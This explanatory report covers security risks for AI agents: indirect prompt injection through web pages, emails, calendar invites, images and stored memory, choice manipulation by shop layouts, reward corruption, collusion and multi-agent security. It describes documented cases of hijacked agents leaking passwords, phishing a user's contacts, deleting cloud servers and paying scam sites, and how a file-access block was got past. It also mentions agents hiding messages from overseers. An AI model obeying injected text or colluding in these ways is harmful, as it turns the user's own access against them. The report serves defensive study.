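# Security risks when AI agents interact: collusion, interference and hijacking by hostile websites

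## What can go wrong when AI agents act for people among other agents and websites?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can act (click, buy, send, run code) as well as answer. The person or organisation it acts for is called its principal. Browser agents read and operate web pages, often inside the user's own logged-in browser. They reached the general public in 2025, when several companies released browsers built around them. People now use agents to shop, book travel, manage calendars, negotiate and write software.

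Much of what an AI agent reads while acting for someone was written by strangers. A web page, review or email may contain text that an attacker wrote for the agent to find, and the other party to a sale may also be an agent, acting for someone else. Researchers who study the security of interacting agents look at the harm attackers can cause in these settings, and at the harm that can arise without an attacker when many agents do what honest people asked of them.

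### How an agent works

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that "AI agent" has no settled definition and bases its own working description on the use of external tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. They count a system as an agent only if it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. They divide an agent into three parts. The model plans. The harness is ordinary software around the model that turns its output into actions and feeds the outcomes back. The scaffold gives the model particular tools, memory and services.

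At the start of each turn of the loop, the harness assembles the context, which is all the text and images the model receives at that step. It consists of the developer's instructions, the user's request, the page now open, the results of earlier actions, and any messages from other agents. The model processes the context and produces text, part of which names an action. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the context for the next turn. This continues until the model's output indicates that the task is complete or the harness stops the loop, for instance to get the user's approval for a payment.

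The loop makes an agent useful because it lets the system try another route when one fails. But what the agent reads at one step also affects what it does at the next, and the model receives the user's request and a stranger's web page in the same context.

### A laptop for under $900

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to buy a laptop for under $900. The agent reads shop pages and reviews, and negotiates the price with a seller's agent. It has a payment card and is logged in to the user's email so it can read order confirmations and login codes.

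A single web page can disrupt a purchase that an agent is making for a user. For example, an attacker could put instructions in a product review that cause the agent to stop shopping and start forwarding the user's mail.

Things can also go wrong without an attacker. Suppose agents for two hundred other buyers are trying to get the same discounted product. Each agent reserves a unit while it keeps comparing options, so the shop shows no stock, even though most of the reservations later lapse unpaid. This is called interference, meaning harm that agents do to one another's tasks, without coordinating, through conflicting goals or shared resources.

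A user's agent can also overpay when the shop pages contain no attacks and stock is plentiful. Suppose every seller's agent asks $899 for a machine that competition would have brought down to $780. The user's agent buys it within budget and reports success, but the user has paid too much. If the sellers' agents coordinated on that price, they colluded. Collusion is coordination that benefits agents or their principals at the expense of others who were entitled to have them act independently.

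Who owns the agents matters a great deal. The user's shopping agent may itself be a small team, with one instance searching, another reading reviews and a third paying. One owner sets that team's goals and permissions and can switch it all off. The seller's agent belongs to somebody else, and the user can neither inspect nor correct it. Reid and colleagues base their framework on this difference. Under "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations bring agents to a shared place, such as a marketplace, and accept its rules. In "open environments", there is no central authority, and it is sensible to distrust a counterparty by default. The laptop buyer's agent could pass through all three in ten minutes as it works with its own helpers, uses a marketplace with terms of use, and then visits an unknown shop on the open web.

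It is harder to say how common such meetings are. Reid and colleagues interviewed a selection of companies and found that, as of mid-2026, organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel. Agents belonging to different employees also encountered each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Consumers' agents were only starting to use companies' services at the time. Because these findings come from interviews in a fast-moving market, they give a rough idea of which kinds of meeting are more common, but no rates.

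### Three meanings of "reward hijacking"

"Reward hijacking" can refer to three quite different attacks on the laptop buyer. "Objective hijacking" is a better umbrella term, covering any attack that makes an agent pursue the attacker's goal instead of its principal's.

People most often use "hijacking" to mean that an instruction replaces the running agent's goal, as with the review that sends the agent into the mailbox. The technique is usually called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 technical post from the US standards agency NIST, calls this "agent hijacking" and classes it as a type of indirect prompt injection. The security community OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 contributors to list the ten most critical risks for agentic applications. FINOS's reference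 page for the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, shows "Agent Goal Hijack" as the first entry. That entry covers more than injected instructions. LatticeFlow, a company that sells AI assessments, paraphrases it as covering manipulation of an agent's objectives, task selection or "decision pathways", by means that include forged messages from other agents and poisoned data.

In choice manipulation, a web page influences which option an agent picks by changing what the agent sees, without giving it any instructions. A filter that looks for commands therefore won't detect it. A shop might list its most profitable laptop first, attach a badge to it, or place an absurdly bad offer beside it for contrast. An agent trying to buy a laptop for under $900 still buys one, but it is worse than the one the agent would have found on a neutral page. Shops have long used these tactics on human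 customers, so it is hard to say where salesmanship ends and an attack begins.

Only reward corruption concerns reward in the technical sense. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is the reward. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in agents to a version of this in which a program can check the result. To corrupt the reward is to falsify the signal by which someone trains or scores the agent. The laptop agent normally receives no reward at the moment it buys, so a hostile page has none to hijack on the spot. But suppose the developer later trains a new model on records of past purchases and counts every order confirmation as a success. A shop that issues confirmations for goods it never ships would then be teaching the next model to buy from it. The damage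 comes months later and reaches every user of that model. (Reward *hacking* is something else again: there the model itself finds behaviour that scores well without doing the task, and no outsider need be involved.)

Security Boulevard's *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026), an article on NIST's request for information about agent security, similarly distinguishes hijacking, poisoning and misalignment. Poisoning, which is tampering with what a model learns from, is the closest of the three to reward corruption. The distinction matters in practice because cleaning up training data does nothing about the review on the shop page, and vice versa.

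Researchers usually report an attack success rate for such attacks, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. This rate depends heavily on the attacker. A defence that stops a fixed list of old attacks may do badly against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack until it works.

### Confused deputies, origins and sandboxes

An agent shopping for a user has access to the user's card and email session because the task requires it, and that access makes the agent worth tricking. An attacker who controls a shop page can't open the user's mailbox from the page, but the agent can, so the attacker only has to get the agent to use its access and doesn't need to steal a password. Computer security has long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using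 it on behalf of a person who lacks that authority.

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops one website's scripts from reading another website's data. The browser identifies each website, or origin, by its scheme (such as https), host (the site's name) and port (a number for the connection). The policy prevents a shop's code from reading a webmail tab, but an agent that reads both tabs for the user can carry information from one to the other.

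A sandbox is a restricted environment that controls which files, networks and accounts a running agent can reach. It can keep the laptop agent out of the user's tax folder, which the agent doesn't need, but it can't withhold the payment card, which the agent needs to finish the errand. Information-flow control is more precise. It labels data by source and secrecy, and blocks actions that would move the data where its label forbids. The agent could then read a login code in the mailbox but not paste it into a shop's review form.

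### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, provides the standard classification of failures between AI agents. It sorts them by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. For example, if two agents shopping for the same user each conclude that the other has not ordered a laptop, the user gets two. To show how this can happen between competent systems, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 on driving conventions, one on the American rule of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and one on an Indian rule of pulling left. Together, the specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experimenters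 deliberately chose conflicting rules, so the 77.5% failure rate doesn't measure how often real agents will disagree, but the result shows that training each agent well for its own surroundings can make the pair work worse together. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable.

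Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome among agents with partly different goals where at least one could have done better without another doing worse. If another buyer's agent gets the last laptop, that is ordinary competition rather than a failure. The two hundred lapsed reservations were a failure because buyers went without laptops that nobody else got. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Each such assistant serves its user faithfully. They therefore argue that aligning every agent with its own principal cannot prevent conflict between principals whose interests diverge, and this argument seems convincing.

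Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wanted. Markets are the classic case, because their efficiency depends on sellers competing. Collusion can happen without developers intending it, since a pricing system may learn that keeping prices high is profitable. The ordinary idea of collusion fits such cases poorly because it tends to assume secrecy and often intent. Reid and colleagues therefore stipulate that words like "negotiate" and "collude" describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, without claiming anything about what the system understands.

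The report lists seven risk factors that can lead to the three failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group showing goals or abilities that no member has), and multi-agent security. Hijacking fits this scheme only loosely, because the three failures describe agents competently pursuing their objectives, and an agent that obeys a hostile review is not doing that. Hammond and colleagues put such vulnerabilities under multi-agent security, and they exclude risks that would arise in essentially the same way with a single agent.

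### The case for a separate field

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that security among agents needs its own discipline. Their central claim is that it is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are each safe can form an unsafe system. If so, testing agents one at a time cannot certify the whole system. They add that an overseer could not rely on reading all the traffic, because agents could hide messages inside ordinary-looking text. Existing fields each cover only part of the problem. Cryptographers know how to let parties that distrust each other compute together, but their models leave out agents that talk in free-form language, and AI security has mostly studied one model at a time.

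The clearest evidence cited is a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which an adversary tried to get AI models to produce vulnerable code. Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model with its safeguards broken, each succeeded less than 3% of the time alone. When the adversary gave the hard but innocent-looking parts to Claude and the objectionable parts to Llama, the success rate rose to 43%. This is good evidence that tests of single models miss what a combination can do. It is weaker evidence that agents become dangerous together on their own, because a person divided the work and Llama's safeguards were already broken.

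Computer scientists have known for decades that two components, each secure alone, can leak information once someone connects them, so Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also somewhat overstate the problem's novelty when they call it structurally different from anything before it. The new elements are that agents connect through open-ended language and can adapt to whatever they connect to.

Besides the attacker's motive and means, they ask where the harmful intent came from (a human operator, the agent's own training, or a mixture), where the attacker sits in the network of agents, and how far its influence spreads. If the laptop agent leaks the user's mail, the loss is the same whether it followed instructions in a review or was badly trained, but the fix is different. They also borrow a pessimistic assumption from network security, that all the compromised agents are working together, so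 the adversary may be a growing coalition.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues then list ten kinds of threat, including swarm attacks by many coordinated agents, cascades that spread from one agent to the next, attacks on the systems that oversee other agents, and the social dilemmas that Hammond and colleagues classify as conflict. They call for research on the design of the environments where agents meet, the provenance of data, protocols, monitoring, containment and attribution. Their stance is openly "anticipatory" in that they want to describe threats that the structure of these systems makes possible but that few people had yet observed in practice, so that defences can be added while the protocols are still young. As a result, the list does not rank threats by likelihood, and it gives a defender with a limited budget little help in deciding what to fix first.

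They report that most deployments already let agents use the credentials of a person or a service account. The shop's records would then show the user's card and login whether the user bought the laptop, the agent bought it as asked, or a hijacked agent bought it for someone else. The same weakness helps a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as several independent parties. Without reliable identities, a buyer's agent that collects five quotes cannot tell whether they came from five sellers or one.

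## How does a web page take over an agent's goal?

A browser agent reads a page to decide what to do next, so anyone who can write on the page can influence what the agent does. This is usually what the user wants, because a shopping agent has to respond to text such as "out of stock" or "enter your postcode" to be useful. Indirect prompt injection exploits this reliance on page text.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a paper on browser agents that grant access without being asked, describes one such attack on a browser that was already on the market. The attacker placed text in a comment on a public page. When a user asked the browser's agent to summarise that page, the agent went to the user's mailbox, read a one-time password and posted it back.

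### From the comment to the mailbox

The attack runs through five steps.

1. The attacker writes the text somewhere an agent is likely to read it. *Mind the Web* (2025) makes the point that this takes no access to the victim's agent. Earlier research on direct injection assumed an attacker who could type to the agent, which is seldom realistic.
2. The user gives the agent an innocent task, and the agent fetches the page. The harness turns the page into text, a screenshot or both.
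3. The stranger's comment enters the same context as the user's request.
4. The model treats the comment as an instruction. Its output names an action the user never asked for, such as opening the mailbox.
5. The harness carries out the action in the user's logged-in browser. The mail site receives a request from a valid session and answers it as usual. The password then enters the context for the next turn, and the agent posts it.

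The agent is a confused deputy here because it uses the user's authority to carry out instructions in the comment.

Security researchers disagree about what to blame for these attacks. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, writes in *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* that its own attacks used no malware or software exploits and that the agents worked as designed. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security consultancy Trail of Bits blames browsers for isolating the agent too little. It compares the result to cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets code to run inside somebody else's page, and cross-site request forgery, where a hostile page makes the user's browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in. Both accounts are right about part of the attack, which works only if the model mistakes a stranger's comment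 for a request and the browser lets the agent use the mailbox after reading it. A reliable fix for either problem would have protected the password.

Text injected into a web page can get an agent to approve an access request. *The Agent Clicks Approve* tested this with agents built on browser-use, an open-source framework, using the models Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In the control runs, the task stayed the same but a harmless note replaced the injected text. None of these 92 runs sent a request to the approval address, although the link to the relevant settings page was still available in 20 of them. So the injected text, rather than aimless wandering by the agents, caused the approvals.

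### Why the model has no boundary between instructions and data

Databases once had a similar weakness. Websites inserted visitors' text directly into database commands, so a visitor could change what a command did by typing command language. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before it processes the text, so it treats anything in the "name" field only as a name.

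A language model has no separate channel of this kind. The harness joins everything in the context into one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the same network processes the whole sequence to produce the next output. Developers mark which part came from the user and which from a web page, and they train models to give the user's part more weight. But the marks are part of the input too, and the model follows them only because it learned a tendency to do so. No outside mechanism enforces this. How much training strengthens the tendency varies a good deal between models.

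Better marking would not settle whether an agent should follow an instruction on a page, because that depends on the task. For example, software documentation may include an instruction to install another package first. An agent summarising the documentation should treat this as information, but the user would expect an agent installing the software to do it. A blanket rule against acting on page text would therefore stop most of the attacks, but also most of the useful work. The agent needs to judge which instructions on a page serve the user, and an attacker can try to mislead that judgement.

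*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a paper on how users can keep control of AI agents, explains the risk through the DOM, the browser's internal tree of everything on a page. Many agents receive a text version of this tree, so any string in it can carry instructions. Agents also identify buttons and links by their names in the tree. An attacker who controls those names can make a button look like one thing to the agent and another to a human, without writing any instructions.

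### The first systematic account

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it. When a model retrieves web pages and documents, someone else can use that text to attack the user. Researchers already knew that a user could type text that replaced an application's goal or extracted its hidden instructions, but they had assumed that the user would be the attacker. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code from a stranger.

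"Not What You've Signed Up For" (Greshake et al., 2023) demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat service, code-completion tools, and applications built for the study. In Microsoft's Edge browser, a chat sidebar could read the page the user had open, and instructions on that page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them.

The taxonomy by Greshake and colleagues covers both how the injected text reaches a model and what harm it can do. An attacker can email the text, trick users into pasting it in, or post it publicly for a search to retrieve. A short injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one. The possible harms are theft of information, fraud, intrusion into systems, malware, manipulated content and denial of service. Greshake and colleagues organised the taxonomy by harm rather than by technique so that it would remain useful as techniques changed,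 and this was a good decision, since the attacks of 2026 fit into it fairly well.

The demonstrations were qualitative examples, so they showed that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work. Greshake and colleagues noticed that an attacker might only need to state a goal, and the model would work out the steps. This ability makes a more capable agent more useful to its principal, and also to an attacker who gains control of it.

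### Where the text sits

A lot of injected text is plainly visible. Strangers can write to an agent through reviews, forum comments, social media posts, emails and calendar invitations. The user may never read this text, because people often use agents to avoid reading it themselves.

Other text is invisible to people but can still reach an agent, which often works from a page's underlying structure, including parts the browser never displays. Attackers can position an element far off the edge of the screen, or put text into comments in the page's code, metadata written for search engines, or the descriptions that websites provide for blind users' screen readers. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* summarises ten cases that researchers at X-Labs found on live websites, which together used most of these hiding places. Some of the text imitated the markers placed around a developer's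 own instructions. The attackers' aims included fraud, deleting data and stealing the keys that give access to paid software services. Several domains shared the same templates, so they may have had a common author or toolkit.

An attacker doesn't need to own the page. *DoomArena* (2025), a framework for testing agents against attacks, models an attacker who buys advertising space on a legitimate site. The attacker puts text in a banner's image description or in a pop-up window, where the agent receives it but the user doesn't see it.

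Images are another route, because many agents work from screenshots. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes two image attacks and a related one on the accessibility tree, the simplified description of a page that browsers build for screen readers. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to choose small pixel changes and reached attack success rates above 96% on five agents. Aichberger and colleagues placed an altered patch in a desktop wallpaper or a social media picture, and it hijacked an agent that happened to capture it in a screenshot during an unrelated task. Johnson and colleagues put optimised strings into the accessibility tree and succeeded more than 83% of the time across five real websites. Text filters cannot catch the image attacks. The survey concludes that they cannot catch the accessibility tree attack either, because none of the three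 arrives as text, but this seems wrong, since the agent receives the tree as text, which a filter could inspect.

Real attackers use these methods. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports on injections observed on live websites. According to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, Unit 42 published its findings in March 2026, documented 22 techniques for constructing the injected text, and described what it believes is the first observed case of someone using injection to get an advert past an AI reviewer. Such findings show that people are attempting these attacks, but provide much less evidence of how often agents have obeyed.

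### Making the text look like part of the task

The crudest injections are instructions to ignore everything the model received before. Developers have known about this pattern for years, and people and filters can spot it easily.

An attacker can do better by writing text that looks like help with the task, which *The Verifiable Action Card* calls "task-aligned injection". Suppose the laptop buyer's agent is trying to check out, and the page describes an extra verification step that involves the user's email. The model doesn't have to choose the attacker over the user, because nothing in its context shows that they want different things.

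BrowseSafe tested how well leading models and specialised classifiers spot injections in realistic pages (described in Security Boulevard, 2026). The most dangerous injections were bland, well-written instructions that blended into the surrounding article or forum post. Detection accuracy also often collapsed when a page's code contained as few as three harmless but distracting passages. These results suggest that a filter that performs well on short, obvious examples could do badly on the web. They concern detection, though, and an agent might fail to flag an injection and still not act on it.

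To blend in, the attacker has to guess the agent's task. Someone who writes on a random news page doesn't know whether the next agent will be summarising, shopping or booking a train. The attacker can get around this by choosing a page that only attracts agents with a certain task. An agent reading the installation guide for a software library is probably trying to install the library, and one of the campaigns Zscaler found relied on this.

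### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The damage an injection can do depends on what the agent can access. To steal data, an attacker needs an agent that can read private data, read content the attacker can write, and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In the one-time password case, the agent could read the mailbox, read the comment, and post. The theft fails if any one of these abilities is missing. Without access to the mailbox, for example, the agent could still obey the comment but would have no password to reveal.

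Any of the three is hard to remove from a browser agent. The web is untrusted content, and people put agents in logged-in browsers because they want them to use private accounts. An inbox supplies both, since it holds the user's secrets and anyone can send mail to it. Zenity demonstrated an attack of this kind on Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. When the victim asked for a summary of an inbox containing one malicious email, the attack copied out the victim's Gmail and shared their whole Google Drive with the attacker. According to Zenity, it worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting.

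An agent can also leak data without sending a message, because loading a web address transmits whatever the address contains. In another Zenity demonstration, a calendar invitation led the agent in Comet, Perplexity's browser, to read files on the user's computer and send them out through an ordinary page load. Blocking the agent from sending email would not have prevented this.

The three-part test only covers data theft. An attacker who wants the agent to make a payment, delete something or send a message in the user's name needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and has the power to take that action. Money can therefore be lost even if the agent has no access to private files.

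### Two campaigns on live websites

The security company Zscaler documented this kind of fraud in July 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* examines two campaigns that Zscaler's researchers found on the open web and tests 26 models against them.

In one campaign, a website posed as the documentation for a Python software library. The attacker filled the page with keywords so that it would rank highly when an agent or a person searched for help installing the library. Hidden text and search-engine metadata presented buying a $3 developer licence as the normal way to clear an error message, and included a payment link. The page also had code for paying in cryptocurrency, and displayed a fake key after payment. Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories that pointed to similar pages.

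To test the trap, the researchers built an agent with tools for browsing and paying, and ran it in a sandbox with no real money. They told it to help developers with coding problems and to decide for itself which tools to use. The agent paid when it ran on four of the 26 models: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The test favoured the attacker by giving the agent no spending limit and explicit permission to act alone, whereas a commercial product might ask the user before paying. The missing limit probably mattered little at $3. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that he suspects the attacker kept the sums small on purpose, to stay below fraud alerts and typical agent spending limits. The test also put the attacker at a disadvantage, because Zscaler used the page as found, and an adaptive attacker would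 have kept rewriting it for the models that refused. Four of the 26 models fell for this particular page, but a different page could easily have worked on a different set, so the figure is not an attack success rate.

The other campaign supports this. Its site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to rank the fake as the authoritative address. The researchers removed the payment tool and asked the agent which sites it could trust for DeBank. No model accepted the fake when the context also contained the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared among other web sources without the official one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. Neither of these models had paid for the fake licence, so resisting one injection did not guarantee that a model would resist the other. Giving the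 model a known good page for comparison was a simple precaution that worked every time in this small test.

It is unclear whether anyone lost money because of an agent's mistake. The wallet in the payment scam had received funds, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used it in earlier schemes. The page also showed human visitors the same payment options. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, mentions financial losses, but the only agent payments Zscaler reported took place in its own sandbox.

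### Atlas and the WhatsApp contacts

OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, in October 2025. Within two days, security experts were warning that attackers could turn its assistant against the user (Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*). According to OpenAI's help page, quoted in Futurism's *Agent Grift*, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, use saved passwords, or log in to the user's accounts without specific approval. The company warned that these limits did not remove every risk.

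Zenity's researchers say they picked Atlas because it was the hardest target they could find. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, which they published in August 2026 at the time of the Black Hat security conference, shows what happened when a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a thread on the social network X. The attacker had planted a comment in the thread with an ordinary-looking link. Atlas followed the link to a page with further instructions, opened WhatsApp's web version, where the user was logged in, read the contact list and sent a phishing message to everyone on it. (A second demonstration, on Amazon, involved another company's agent.)

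Zenity Labs calls the underlying problem "intent collision". The user had asked Atlas to go to a thread, find a link and complete a sign-up, so following a link from the thread was reasonable. The attack then took over the later steps of an errand that had begun legitimately. It needed none of the abilities that OpenAI had withheld, because sending a WhatsApp message takes only a logged-in tab and some clicking, not downloaded files or saved passwords. The phishing message came from a friend's real account, which made it more convincing than the same text from a stranger.

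A recorded demonstration shows that an attack can work but not how often it does, and Zenity sells protection against such attacks. But independent work supports the general finding. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, an academic study of seven agentic browsers, includes a full attack on Atlas in which a successful injection lets one website reach another through the agent.

Zenity reported the WhatsApp attack to OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report, but the flaw was still unpatched at publication in August, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. SecurityWeek attributes the delay to the lack of an easy patch, because the attack relies on the product's purpose of reading web content and acting on it across the user's accounts. Anthropic had received the findings on its Chrome extension in December and January and classified them as "informative",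 and they also remained unpatched in August.

After Zenity disclosed the calendar attack, Perplexity put a hard block on its agent's access to local files, but the model remained just as ready to follow the instructions in the invitation. Zenity got past the block twice, both times by writing the file's address in a form the block didn't cover. A hard block on a dangerous action is still worth having because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it has to cover every route to the action, and this one covered only the route in the bug report.

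### Instructions that outlast the session

Closing the tab ends most of these attacks, but not if the agent has saved the injected text. Many assistants keep notes between sessions, such as the user's preferences or facts about their work, and the harness puts relevant notes into the context of later conversations. If injected text gets into the notes, it comes back in every session that retrieves them, even though the hostile page may be long gone. The model also has more reason to rely on the text, because it now appears among the assistant's stored notes about its own user. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an attack could persist by copying itself into memory.

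Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *GenAI and the emergence of persistent memory threats* describes how the security company LayerX found a way to plant hidden instructions in ChatGPT's memory through Atlas. The attacker tricks a logged-in user into triggering a cross-site request forgery, and the forged request writes the instructions into memory. OpenAI's help page said that the agent mode in Atlas could neither read nor write those memories. This restriction doesn't stop the attack, because the forged request comes from the user's browser rather than the agent. It may still have limited the damage by keeping the planted instructions away from agent mode, which can click and buy.

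Agents can also treat records that weren't designed as memory, such as browser history, as if they were. Zenity's researchers needed only one click, by the user or the agent, to plant false entries in a browser's history, which agents later read as fact about the user. On Google's Gemini in Chrome, the planted history led the agent to delete live servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account. On Microsoft's Edge, the agent leaked the victim's private browsing history, and on Atlas it gave the attacker access to a private code repository. The entries need not look like commands, because an agent that mistakes them for the user's own activity can draw the wrong conclusion by itself. A filter that looks for instructions would therefore have little to detect.

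Stored documents carry the same risk. Zscaler warns that if an agent mistakes a fake site for a genuine one and saves it to a knowledge base, later queries will retrieve it as a vetted source. Cleaning up means finding everything the agent saved after it read the hostile page, which requires a record of where each item came from. Zenity says the planted history entries stay until the user clears the browser's history by hand, and few users would think to do that after an attack they didn't notice.

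## Can a website bias an agent's choices or its reward without giving it orders?

The false history entries that led Gemini in Chrome to delete live servers didn't need to contain a command. An online shop has even less need of one, because an agent has to choose using the shop's own page, and the shop decides which laptop comes first, which one carries a badge and when the delivery charge appears. Choice manipulation works through these decisions. A page might also cause harm much later, if a developer trains a new model on records of what an agent did there.

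### How a small cue flips a choice

In a simple model, a shopping agent assigns each option a value and picks the highest. In an invented example, laptop A is worth 0.80 to the user and laptop B is worth 0.75, so on a neutral page the agent buys A. If the shop puts a "top pick" badge on B that adds 0.10 to its perceived value, B scores 0.85 and the agent buys it, although it is still worth 0.75 to the user.

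The user loses 0.05. In this model, a cue worth 0.10 can never make the user lose more than 0.10 on one purchase, because it cannot change the agent's choice when the gap between the options is wider than that. The cue may matter much more to the seller, since it decides every close choice in the seller's favor.

Real agents don't always make the same choice twice, so economists usually let the probability of a choice rise with its value (the logit model). If the randomness in the laptop example has a scale of 0.05, the agent buys B 27% of the time without the badge and 73% of the time with it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) uses a model of this kind, with perceived value equal to weighted quality, minus weighted price, plus a bias term. Its position effects add up to 1.30, while quality and price together move the value by about 0.15. In this model, a product's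 position on the page therefore affects the agent's choice far more than quality and price do, though the figures are assumptions based on experiments with AI models from 2025.

A language model doesn't have to compute any such number internally, but some newer systems come close to doing so. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) tests models that output a probability for each option, and the agent carries out the most probable one.

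A filter for instructions won't catch this, because "top pick" is a claim about a laptop and the order of a list isn't text. The filter can't delete everything persuasive either, since the user wants the agent to consider ratings and reviews. Checking the agent's actions against the request doesn't help much, because the user asked for a laptop under $900 and the agent bought one.

### Position, badges and descriptions

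Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured these effects in ACES, a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. For each product category, they generated 500 versions of the page with random product positions, random "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining" tags, and slightly altered prices, ratings and review counts. An agent received a screenshot and picked one product. Because the researchers assigned the tags at random, differences in product quality can't explain the tags' effects.

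They then fitted a logit model in which each cue adds a fixed amount to a product's value. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06. That multiplies the odds of a sale by about 2.9, so a product with a 10% chance of selection rises to 24.3%. The same calculation for other changes gives these chances, again starting from 10%:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
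|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column and Claude the middle two. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to one of the positions Claude chose most often raised its selection rate about fivefold, from 4.5%. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, so a shop that had tuned its page to the preview version would have had to redo that work.

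Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. The bias also persisted when the researchers replaced the page with a plain ranked list of product data, so it doesn't come from how models process images. Adding an instruction to prioritise price reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge, but some position bias remained.

Sellers can also influence a buying agent by rewording their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing features. The rewrite had no statistically significant effect in three quarters of cases. In the rest, the effect was sometimes large, as when a mousepad gained 21.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer.

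The default prompt in these experiments said that the shopper had no particular requirements, so an agent could reasonably treat a platform's endorsement as information. The position effect is harder to justify, because the researchers shuffled the positions at random.

### The first offer usually wins

Offers from sellers' agents arrive one at a time, unlike the products on a shop page, which appear together. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Customers' agents search for businesses, message their agents, receive proposals and pay. The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses in a run. A customer gets full value if the order includes every item and amenity requested, and no value otherwise. The score is that value minus the price paid.

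The buying agents were strongly biased towards the first proposal, accepting it 60–100% of the time depending on the model and market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. Even in the least biased case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the agent accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that speed generally had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

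When offers differ, a seller who knows that agents take the first acceptable one can profit by replying fast with a worse deal. A business that improves its product instead may lose the sale because agents don't wait for its offer. Customers' total benefit also fell when the search returned a hundred results instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more results start more conversations with unsuitable businesses and then accept an early, poor proposal.

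Some businesses also used their descriptions to try to manipulate the buyer. They claimed false credentials, invented happy customers, spread fear about competitors, or injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, though a strong injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Injections often diverted every payment when the buyer was GPT-4o or one of two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The small models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or popularity.

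Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the dishonest text, but in some conditions it always took the first offer. Learning to distrust sellers' claims does not protect an agent against a bias toward the first offer.

### Do newer models do better?

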